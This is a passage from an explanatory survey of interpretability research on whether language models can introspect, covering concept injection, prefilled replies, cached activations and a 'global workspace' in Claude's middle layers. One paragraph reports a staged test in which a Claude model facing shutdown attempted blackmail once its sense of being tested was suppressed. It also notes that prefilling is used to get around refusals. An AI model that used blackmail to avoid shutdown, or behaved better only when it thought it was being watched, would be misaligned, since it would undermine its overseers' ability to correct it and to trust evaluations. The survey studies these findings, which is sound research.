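The circuit lies in Gemma's ordinary layers, so it is not a purpose-built part. It also isn't an outside system reading the model's activations, since the model runs without the transcoders used to reveal the circuit.

Gemma's detection mechanism comes closer to being a learned circuit, because training produced it, researchers can locate its later stage, and they can block most reports by switching the gates back on. Singh and colleagues cite it as a first step towards showing that a model has a monitoring process separate from the processes it monitors. But a learned circuit should also be separable, and the evidence for that is thin. With the gates back on, the model could still name most of the concepts it had named before, but the researchers do not report whether it could still answer ordinary questions normally.

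Most of the circuit's parts seem to be shared with other tasks. Features for geology and astronomy surely have other uses, and the gates also respond to ordinary text in which someone is about to say "no". The way so many ordinary features act together on the gates may be specific to detection. Lindsey left open what everyday purpose his hypothetical detector would serve, and the purpose of this arrangement is still unknown. It may help the model drop a default "no" when there is evidence against it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku stops declining to answer when it recognises a name.

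This purpose is hard to investigate further because Macar and colleagues added large vectors that would rarely, if ever, arise in normal use. They do not know whether the circuit also contributes to reports about a model's ordinary states. One informative experiment would be to hold the gates at a high level while the model answers simple geography questions. If it wrongly answered "no" to those too, the gates would be part of how the model answers questions in general, and only the carriers' influence on them could count as monitoring.

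## Looking back at earlier tokens: forced words and cached concepts

In the Gemma experiments, the researchers were still adding the concept vector when the model began its answer. By contrast, when a model is asked about something it wrote earlier, the computation for that earlier token has finished, and the layers at a later token can use its cached results. The same weights run both times, so no part of the network has to monitor itself while it runs.

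The KV cache is the record that the later run reads. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel (the online name of Theia Pearson-Vogel, the Vogel of the earlier sections), Vaněk and colleagues describe the cache as a hidden state that persists within a conversation. They reject the common belief that language models keep no state from one token to the next. They add that a provider can delete the cache and recompute it, and the model will continue exactly as before.

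So in ordinary use, the text and the weights together determine everything in the cache. The cache gives a later token access to computation already done over many layers. For example, layer 40 at the new token receives results that took 40 layers to compute. It would otherwise have to reconstruct them from the words using only the layers beneath it.

This complicates experiments, because a model could use the conversation alone to correctly identify a word as not its own. Researchers avoid this problem by changing the cached activations but not the text.

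### A word the model did not choose

Users of some models can prefill a reply, which means they write its opening and the model treats those words as its own. Lindsey used this to test whether Claude models refer to their earlier states. He showed a model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked what word came to mind. He then prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

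Lindsey repeated the exchange but added the forced word's vector at the tokens of the sentence, before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often. In the "bread" example, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then called the reason strange and backed away from it. Lindsey counted such cases as acceptances, so some of the acceptances are doubtful.

He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words with two controls. Injecting a random word at the sentence reduced the apologies less than injecting the matching one, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the effect. When he injected the matching word after the forced reply, at the tokens of the follow-up question, he found no similar effect. The concept of bread therefore has to be present before the forced word, not just while the model answers. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other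 Claude models showed a smaller one.

The injection worked best slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. It did not change the verdict when applied about two thirds of the way up, the best layer for reporting injected thoughts. Under the reading rule, the layers that compare the word with earlier states are therefore probably lower down.

The two experiments had different best layers for injection, which is evidence against a single monitor for both tasks. A monitor in a late layer could read injections at either depth, so the best layers should have been similar. But Lindsey computed each vector at the layer where he injected it, so the vectors also differ between layers, and some of the difference in best layers may reflect how well each layer represents the concept.

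### Checking whether the word fits

The model could do this task with less introspection, because "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a painting and any reader of the conversation could guess that it was an accident. Lindsey places the model's possible strategies on a spectrum. At one end, the model uses the raw text to work out again what it would have said. At the other, it looks up the prediction it made at the time.

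The model can't be checking only the words, because the words are the same in both versions and its verdict changes. But it could be checking against a distorted impression of the sentence. With the bread vector injected at its tokens, the sentence about the painting may register as partly about bread, and then "bread" fits. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy the sentence correctly, to make sure the injection had not overwritten it. But copying may rely on early layers, which an injection halfway through the model doesn't affect.

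The location of any intention is also unclear. The model chooses its word at the last token before the reply, but Lindsey injected the vector at the sentence. Later layers may have carried the concept of bread to that last token and changed the prediction there, which would be something like an altered intention. Or the follow-up question may have caused the model to read the sentence tokens directly. Restoring the normal activations at the last token while leaving the injection at the sentence could distinguish these explanations.

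Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may be the "concordance heads" that Kamath and colleagues described. Such a head's query would represent the word in the reply, and its key would represent the word the model had been about to write. A close match would indicate that the model had intended the word in the reply. Training could produce this mechanism without any pressure to introspect, because knowing whether a text is going as expected helps to predict what follows. Post-training may strengthen it, since people often use prefilled replies to get around a model's refusals.

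In practice, models probably detect forced words partly from cues in the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that a mismatch in style is the main influence on whether models flag a prefilled passage as foreign.

### Replacing the cached question

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested the cache more directly. They told Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. They paired each open question, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, with a question of the same length that named a particular topic, such as haggis.

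When the researchers prefilled the answer to the open question with words such as "Haggis is", the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. They then let it finish the answer and replaced the keys and values at the user's question with those from a question about the prefilled topic. The probability dropped below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen a topic, swapping in the keys and values from a specific question led it to report a prefill that had never happened. This worked for all eight topics they tried, with at least one choice of when to make the swap.

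The words and activations of the answer were the same before and after the swap, so the verdict must depend on the cached states at the question. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored there. But the experiment doesn't isolate an intention, because the new keys and values also carry the content of the other question. The layers that read them process the answer as if the user had asked about haggis, and "Haggis is" would be a good way to begin answering that question. The simpler explanation, that the model checks whether the answer fits, is consistent with this result too.

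They have separate evidence that the post-trained model settles on a topic before it writes. In 50 replies to each open question, it concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model did. When a prefill forced it onto another topic, its later predictions became less certain, whereas the base model's became more certain.

The swap still changed the verdict when the researchers made it only as the model began to analyse its finished answer. The comparison therefore seems to happen on request rather than in a monitor that runs all the time.

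Llama has a signal that represents how surprising each new token is, given what it had predicted. Steering towards higher surprise spreads its next prediction over more options. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for surprise and uncertainty, and a remainder. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. So Llama's report about prefilling doesn't depend on the surprise signal. They ran this test on one model with simple prompts.

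### Concepts in Qwen's cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injection altogether before asking about it. Their study, *Latent Introspection* (February 2026), used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processes the user's first message and a fixed reply consisting of a pair of brackets.
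2. Remove the vector but keep the cache.
3. Add a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and start the reply with "The answer is".
4. Read off the probability that the next word is "yes".

The text is identical with and without an injection, and the model has written nothing of its own. In Lederman and Mahowald's prompt-only steering, the vector was also applied during the question, but here it is removed before the question. Any difference in the probability of "yes" therefore has to come from the cached states of the first turn.

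The method comes from an earlier blog study, *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, in which vgel injected the concept "cat" and tried four versions of the first message. One version added a document that explains how information flows through a transformer and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

| First message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" after injecting "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.15% | 0.52% |
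| With the document | 0.76% | 53.1% |
| With the document, but the wrong location for the injection | 3.3% | 22.3% |
| With meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% |

*Latent Introspection* averages its results over nine concepts, with ten versions of each concept's vector. Injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% without the document, and from 0.8% to 39.9% with it. The document therefore greatly increased detection while adding only 0.6 percentage points to false positives. These figures are average probabilities, not shares of written replies, and "no" was still the more likely answer on average.

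The model's answer depended more on the injection with the document than without it. Godet's difference between the "yes" and "no" logits helps to distinguish this from a general increase in the model's tendency to say "yes", which would shift clean and injected runs equally. By a rough conversion from the averages, the injection moved this difference by about 0.4 without the document and 4.4 with it.

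It is less clear why the document has this effect. It gives the model an argument, but it also lengthens the message over which the vector is active. For "cat", the same conversion gives a shift of 5.4 with the filler and 5.0 with the document, so length might explain the whole increase. But in vgel and colleagues' averages over nine concepts, the filler's shift was only about 1.8.

The model probably doesn't follow the document's explanation, judging by its results with other prompts. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was between 68% and 84% (chance is 50%) and was highest with the filler. With the document, the accurate question reached about 70%. The model did no worse when the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently can't tell what they did to it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered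 accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model then answered "yes" in 97% of clean runs.

The controls rule out a push towards "yes" on every question. On questions with obvious answers, "yes" moved by less than 0.2 points. Random vectors of matching size raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors in the same conditions. But on questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, "yes" moved by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts it moved more on these questions than on the question about injection, although not with the document. An injection may therefore have more influence when the model is unsure.

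### Which of nine concepts

The researchers also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in a new order each time, and asked which one they had injected. They measured the result as mutual information, which is the amount that knowing the injected concept reduces the uncertainty about the model's answer:

information = H(answer) − H(answer, given the injected concept)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the model always picked the right concept out of nine, and zero if its answers were unrelated to the injection. The document raised the information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, which is roughly the difference between narrowing nine equally likely candidates to six and narrowing them to four.

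Most of this comes from a few concepts, as the results with the document show:

| Injected concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average, whatever was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model often picks "programming" and "truth" regardless of the injection, so its high scores on them mean less than they appear to. "Love" is better evidence, because the model chose it about eight times as often after the matching injection as it did on average. The results for "bread" show no sign that the model had any information about the injection.

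The highest value, 1.66 bits, came from a prompt with poetic talk of echoes and a document on the history of human introspection. The information was highest where the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance, so the cache can carry information about the concept that those answers don't reflect. Across the 24 prompts, the information rose with the rate of "yes" answers after an injection (correlation 0.68), and the researchers suggest that the two tasks draw on a common capacity. But that rate doesn't account for false positives, and the correlation wasn't significant in either of the two larger models.

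### The signal fades in the last layers

The researchers got these figures for concept identification by using the logit lens to read the model's preferences at layer 62. Figures based on the final answer would have been lower. In the blog study, vgel had found that the probability of "yes" rose in the later layers and then fell steeply in the last two. *Latent Introspection* reports the same pattern over more concepts and prompts. The signal appears at about layer 48, well after the last layer with an injection. The probability of "yes" after an injection is close to 100% between layers 58 and 62, then drops sharply in the final two or three layers. Information about the concept peaks at layers 61 and 62 and then also drops.

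This resembles the late reversal that Lederman and Mahowald found in two much larger models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that the ratio of "yes" to "no" in those models' middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in clean runs. vgel and colleagues infer that the 20% Lindsey measured from Claude's written replies may be a lower bound on what the model registers.

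That may be right, but a "yes" in layer 60 isn't yet a settled answer that later layers suppress. In the blog study, the probability of "yes" also rose somewhat in those layers without an injection, so part of the late signal is unrelated to detection. vgel suggests that a circuit around layers 46 to 52 is accurate but not very sensitive, and that a later one is sensitive but less accurate. If so, the last layers might be correcting a bias towards "yes".

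Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider three possible causes but test none. Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. Pretraining may have made such claims improbable, because few texts describe an AI that can introspect. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. A mechanism like the gates in Gemma 3 27B is also plausible, but nobody has looked for one in this model.

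### Persistence without recognition

Lederman and Mahowald object that this experiment doesn't clearly distinguish a concept that steering has made more probable from one that the model recognises as injected. A vector for love changes the keys and values of the first turn, and those changes stay in the cache. When the list arrives, attention can match the entry "love" to them as it would match a word in the text. The model would then be choosing the topic that seems to have come up, like a student in a comprehension test, and need not represent that topic as one of its own states. The injection also covers mostly the user's message, so nothing marks the concept as the model's thought.

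Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have a partial reply. Steering ends before the model answers, and the answer is a digit whose meaning changes with each shuffle, so a tendency to write words about love would not produce the right digit. They accept that persistence could still explain the results, and that a question about which concept seems salient can be answered from the concept itself. They claim only that later processing reads the lingering state and reports on it, and say that none of their results requires a process that represents the state as a state. Anomaly detection combined with persistence could produce both the "yes" and the choice from the list.

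On that account, the observer is ordinary attention reading the cache, and the reports come from shared machinery. The researchers have not given Qwen a test like Singh and colleagues' to see whether it can distinguish an injected concept from a first message about that concept.

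## A shared workspace in Claude's middle layers

A model could report some of its own processing without a separate monitor if its ordinary representations are in a form that the circuits producing its words can use. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a candidate for such a form in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that the middle layers of Claude models hold a small set of concepts in a common format. Many circuits read and write these concepts, including those that produce self-reports. On this account, a model can tell a user that it was thinking of soccer without a separate part monitoring its thinking, because the concept was already available to the circuit that names a sport.

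Global workspace theory is an account of how the brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel, and information becomes available to all of them once it enters a small shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude has something that functions this way, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. They ran most experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and larger Opus 4.5.

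### The Jacobian lens

To find the concepts a model could talk about, the researchers measured how each direction in the residual stream affects what the model writes, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer ℓ and a token position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the final layer's stream at the same position and at every later one. The answer is a Jacobian, a matrix with one entry for each pair of dimensions.
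3. Average these matrices over all positions and over 1,000 prompts.
4. Multiply any activation from layer ℓ by the averaged matrix, then apply the unembedding.

Steps 2 and 3 give the averaged Jacobian, and step 4 gives the readout:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

Here h is a residual stream vector, W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model write.

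The averaging separates a direction's general tendency from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another. The two effects cancel, so the lens doesn't associate that direction with "spider". A direction that raises the score in most contexts stays associated with the word.

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J(ℓ) set to the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. The two lenses agree in the last layers but not in earlier ones. On a question that the model answers by going from Mars to its colour, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave meaningless fragments in the lower ones. A third method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output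 from each layer. It listed "red" from early on and mostly skipped the intermediate steps.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked which directions the model uses. Removing the direction found with the Jacobian lens for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction found with either of the other lenses.

### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a combination of enough lens vectors can produce any activation. The J-space therefore includes only activations that combine a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative coefficients. If there were three lens vectors in a plane and only one could be used at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin.

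The limit is 25 because only about 25 lens vectors each improve the fit to a typical activation more than a random direction would. Gurnee and colleagues call the exact number somewhat arbitrary.

An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation, and the remainder is the difference between the two. The component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The same neurons carry both the component and the remainder, so to suppress the component, researchers have to subtract particular directions at every position.

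The readouts are meaningful between about 38% and 92% of the way up the model. Below that range they are mostly noise, which could mean that the early layers hold no such concepts or that the lens can't read them. Above it, they switch to showing the token the model is about to write.

### Reports and silent reasoning

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "soccer" highly, and the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "soccer" and "rugby" lens vectors in the activation, leaving the rest of it unchanged. For example, five units of "soccer" and one of "rugby" would become one of "soccer" and five of "rugby". After the swap, the model said it had thought of rugby.

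This shows that the report depends on the lens vector, but the result follows partly from the definition of a lens vector, which is a direction that makes the model more likely to write a word. It is less obvious that the same vectors should matter for reasoning the model never writes down.

The researchers tested this with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one hidden step, such swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

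Swapping the hidden step worked about 17% earlier than swapping the answer itself. If the vector for "spider" had contained a little of "8", and the swap had changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They obtained vectors for whole concepts without using the lens, split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

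| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers (naming a sport, animal and so on) | New answer in first place (questions with a hidden step) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the J-space part contained only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row shows that even the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. Reports and silent reasoning therefore depend on the same small part of the activation, as the hypothesis of shared machinery predicts.

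The researchers also ran a version of Lindsey's injection test, adding a lens vector only while the model read the user's message. In most trials the model later named the right concept, such as lightning. They scored the word at the point where the reply names the thought, so the test is better evidence that the model can name an injected concept than that it can detect one.

With no injection, the model's most likely word at that point was "elephant", which the lens had already ranked highly at a comma in the question. So a model may name whichever concept the prompt happened to bring into its J-space.

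### Holding a concept in mind

Lindsey's 2025 study of Claude models had already tested whether a model can keep a concept active without writing about it. He told models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then compared the activations at the sentence's tokens with the concept vector for that word. The match was above the baseline in both cases, but stronger when the model was told to think about the word. In the more recent models, the match faded by the last layers, so the concept was active in the middle of the network without affecting the words the model wrote.

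The lens shows more of what a model does with such an instruction. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout included "orange", "fruit" and "thinking". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout included "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence as usual.

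This control is weak in some respects and depends heavily on wording. Just mentioning a concept brought it into the J-space almost as reliably as telling the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear. Describing the concept as irrelevant to the task worked better, reducing it well below the level for a mere mention.

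The control also seems limited to the J-space. In one test, the model read JavaScript code after being told to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the lens readout, but a probe that detects Python code from the rest of the activation barely responded, although it responded strongly to real Python code. The instruction activated the concept of Python but barely changed how the model represented the code.

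The right answer to an arithmetic problem appeared less often in the readout when the model also had to hold a concept in mind. It reached the top five in 72% of trials when the model had to think about fruit while solving the problem, compared with 95% when it had only the arithmetic.

None of this requires monitoring. A model can follow an instruction to think about aquariums if the instruction activates the concept, without any part checking whether it worked. The model would need such a check to report whether it had succeeded.

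### One concept, many uses

A shared format should let different circuits use the same representation. To test this, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 several prompts about France and made the same internal edit each time, replacing "France" with "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model had kept a separate copy of "France" for each kind of question.

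The results were more mixed across all 192 swaps the researchers tried, which involved countries, months, animals and numbers. The matching answer came first in 76 of them, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between numbers did. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was weak in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in the J-space along directions that don't match the number words.

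The weights also provide evidence of sharing. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, and certain attention heads specialise in copying J-space content from one position to later ones. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads that scored highest on this copying, the model named an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling these heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads.

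Disabling these heads stops the report and leaves most text prediction intact, but that doesn't show they are a learned circuit for self-report. They carry all kinds of J-space content, and a concept injected into the user's message has to reach the reply through attention, so disabling the heads that carry it would block the report whatever else they do. To call these heads separate, one would need to know how the model reasons without them, which the researchers don't describe.

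### What works without the J-space

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it read the question that followed. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

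If a model can detect a foreign sentence without using the J-space, as in that last result, then in the injection experiments it may also detect an odd activation without the J-space and need it only to name the concept. This would fit the split between detection and naming in Gemma 3 27B. It is only a suggestion, because a foreign sentence is an oddity in the text, not in the activations, and nobody has tested the same split with this lens in Gemma.

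The model can also use information that is missing from the J-space. To break lines at a regular width, it has to track how many characters it has written. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the character count, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

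They then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every position, they removed the ten strongest lens vectors over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. Under the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden step dropped almost to zero, and it was much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working.

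Some of this damage may affect wording rather than reasoning, because lens vectors also make later words in the text more likely, and the exception covered only the next word. The loss of hidden steps is better evidence because the swaps support the same conclusion.

When asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 normally use the language of feeling and sensation. Under a milder suppression of the J-space, they still wrote fluently but in a more mechanical tone. Disturbances of the same size in other directions had little effect. The tone changed in the same way when the models described someone else, such as a person who has just opened a letter after years of silence. So this part of the J-space supports writing about experience in general, not just the model's reports about itself.

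### "Fictional", "BUT" and "damn"

Comparing a post-trained model with its base model gives better candidates for self-monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues found three kinds of words in the post-trained model's J-space that were rare or much weaker in the base model.

The first kind appeared during role-play. When the system prompt told the model to play a demon, a poet or one of 38 other characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked in the top ten at the start of its turn, but they did not when the model played its usual character. The researchers interpret this as the model marking its coming reply as different from what it would normally say. A simpler reading is that the prompt describes a role-play, and post-training may have made the model inclined to add disclaimers to fiction. Recognising fiction is a judgement about the text, much like recognising a negative film review.

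The second came from forced choices, in which the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then prefilled a reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" was prominent in the readout right after the prefilled choice, far more so than after the preferred option, a false fact or a choice that plainly didn't suit a third person. The model argued for the forced option in 88% of cases without voicing the objection, but argued for the false facts and unsuitable choices in only 3%.

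This is harder to explain from the text alone, since the words don't show which option the model prefers. Some process has to compare the choice with the model's own leanings, as in the tests with a forced word. But the preference may exist only in the weights, as an expectation that an argument for cheap food will be followed by a "but". The model could then produce the signal without representing the preference as its own.

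The third appeared when the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept entered the J-space anyway, in both the base model and the post-trained one. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept.

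The data don't establish that "damn" is the output of a monitor that has caught the forbidden thought, because suppression failed in nearly every trial, leaving almost no successes to compare with. The instruction itself could also evoke failure, since people often mention it as one that nobody can follow. Gurnee and colleagues call the interpretation speculative and say they have not shown that the failure causes the words. It would help to remove the intruding concept from the J-space and check whether "damn" disappears too.

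They also don't show that any of these words affects what the model writes about itself. They did run such a test for another judgement, using a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space early on. After the researchers removed a set of such directions, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. A judgement in the J-space can therefore shape both the model's words and its actions, but this one concerned the model's situation rather than its own processing.

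Even if "damn" does depend on the failed suppression, the J-space would be where a monitor's output appears, not the monitor itself. Some circuit would have to detect that the concept was present despite instructions and write the result there. The researchers have not identified what puts representations into the J-space, so they can't say whether "damn" gets there through a special circuit or through the same processes as "spider" and "nine".

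### The limits of the comparison

According to the theory, the brain's workspace receives output from distinct specialist processors and broadcasts back to them through loops. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they found no clearly separable input processors in Claude and that the broadcast happens within one feedforward pass.

The lens also finds only concepts named by a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and the reader has to guess the rest. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of one thought or three unrelated items. For some activations, the top words make no sense. Extensions for longer words and phrases exist, but they are less reliable or need much more computation. A monitor's output might well need a longer description, such as "my answer was a guess", which a single-token lens would show only in fragments.

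Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux to develop the version of the theory that ties it to particular neurons. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. In their view, a conscious machine would need to make information globally available for flexible use and to monitor itself, for example by detecting its errors and representing what it doesn't know.

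Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space meets the first condition and shows only preliminary signs of the second. They are particularly struck that the base model already has a workspace but doesn't seem to monitor itself. If a model can have the workspace without self-monitoring, then whatever one thinks about consciousness, the workspace alone is not a monitor, and post-training must have added whatever the three kinds of words reflect.

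They also list differences from the brain. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which they call ignition, and their first draft objected that nobody had shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then tested it by giving the model blends of two country names:

input = (1 − α) × vector for country B + α × vector for country A

In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly as α rose from 0 to 1. From about 38% of the way up the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This resembles ignition, but the rest of the activation switched almost as sharply as the J-space part, so the effect may be a general feature of the middle layers rather than a sign of entry to the workspace.

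The J-space holds fewer distinct concepts than the count of 25 suggests, because many of the 25 overlap. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any time, and one or two at a single layer. Capacity had been a concern because 25 is far more than the three or four items that human working memory is usually estimated to hold.

Dehaene and Naccache also note that the brain's workspace should have its own neurons, while the J-space shares ordinary units with everything else. They consider such details largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious. But this detail is central to locating a module, because researchers can't remove the J-space by removing a group of neurons.

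There is still little independent evidence from open models. Anthropic released its code, and Neuronpedia hosts the lens for several open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model and contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Wang and Reid got mixed results with the same lens. Their standard model failed to name injected concepts, whereas Sonnet 4.5 named them in most trials. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace depends on a model's size.

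### What stays out of reach of report

If reports depend on the J-space, a model should be unable to describe processing that never enters it, which is most of what the network does. The features the researchers examined outside the J-space were mostly bookkeeping features, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

Information the model uses can become reportable, though, if a question that requires it comes before the passage. Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after one of two questions. When the question was which word would come next, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When the question was what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The model used the property both times but made it reportable only when the question required it. This one case confirms that a question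 asked beforehand can change what the layers store, as the reading rule allows.

The model may use the J-space for only part of a calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. It also showed "doubled", and when the researchers swapped this for "tripled", the answer changed from 49 to 70, so the J-space held one of the operations as well as the results. But 21 appeared already complete, and swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, which suggests that the model did the first addition outside the J-space.

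This fits the mistaken account that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave of adding 36 and 59, although nobody has applied the lens to that conversation. Dehaene and Naccache draw the same connection and compare it with cases in which people sincerely give fictitious explanations of their own choices. A model in this position could correctly report that 21 was a step and that it doubled 21. If asked how it reached 21, it would have to rely on what it had learned about how people add.

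## Chain of thought as computation and as self-report

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, its computation did not include carrying. If a model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the one", it can use that line when generating later tokens, so carrying can become part of how it reaches the answer. Researchers call such text a chain of thought, and since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models" to write one before they answer. The chain looks like a self-report, but its accuracy depends on what role the text plays in the model's computation.

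### A loop through the text

Under the reading rule, layer 5 at one token cannot read what layer 37 computed at an earlier token. A written token can carry a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones. If the upper layers compute "15" and the program picks that token, it enters the next pass at the embedding, below the first layer, so every layer can use it. This can happen again with each token the model writes. In a model with 62 layers, a chain of 100 tokens allows up to 6,200 layers of computation in sequence.

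Chain of thought also loosens two limits on monitoring. At a single token position, a layer that detects an error can't make a lower layer run again, and no layer can check the highest monitoring layer. If the model writes "that can't be right", the lower layers can redo the work in the following passes, and the model can reconsider the doubt in a later sentence. But each token passes on only a few bits of what the layers computed, so the model can act on a doubt in this way only if it puts the doubt into words.

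### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Suppose an object can rest in any of 60 orientations, and someone gives a list of rotations to apply in order. The task is to name the final orientation. The order matters, as it does when you tip a book forward and then turn it to the left, so the natural method is to go step by step:

orientation after step i = rotation i applied to the orientation after step i − 1

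The minute hand of a clock also has 60 positions, but its moves are easier to combine. If it starts at the hour and moves forward by 10, 25 and 40 minutes, in any order, the total is 75 and the hand ends at 15. A network can add up all the moves at once, however many there are.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much more a transformer can compute when it writes out intermediate steps. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems in a fixed number of stages, whatever the length of the input, if each stage can do a lot of work in parallel. The clock problem is in this class, but the rotation problem is not, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

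| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
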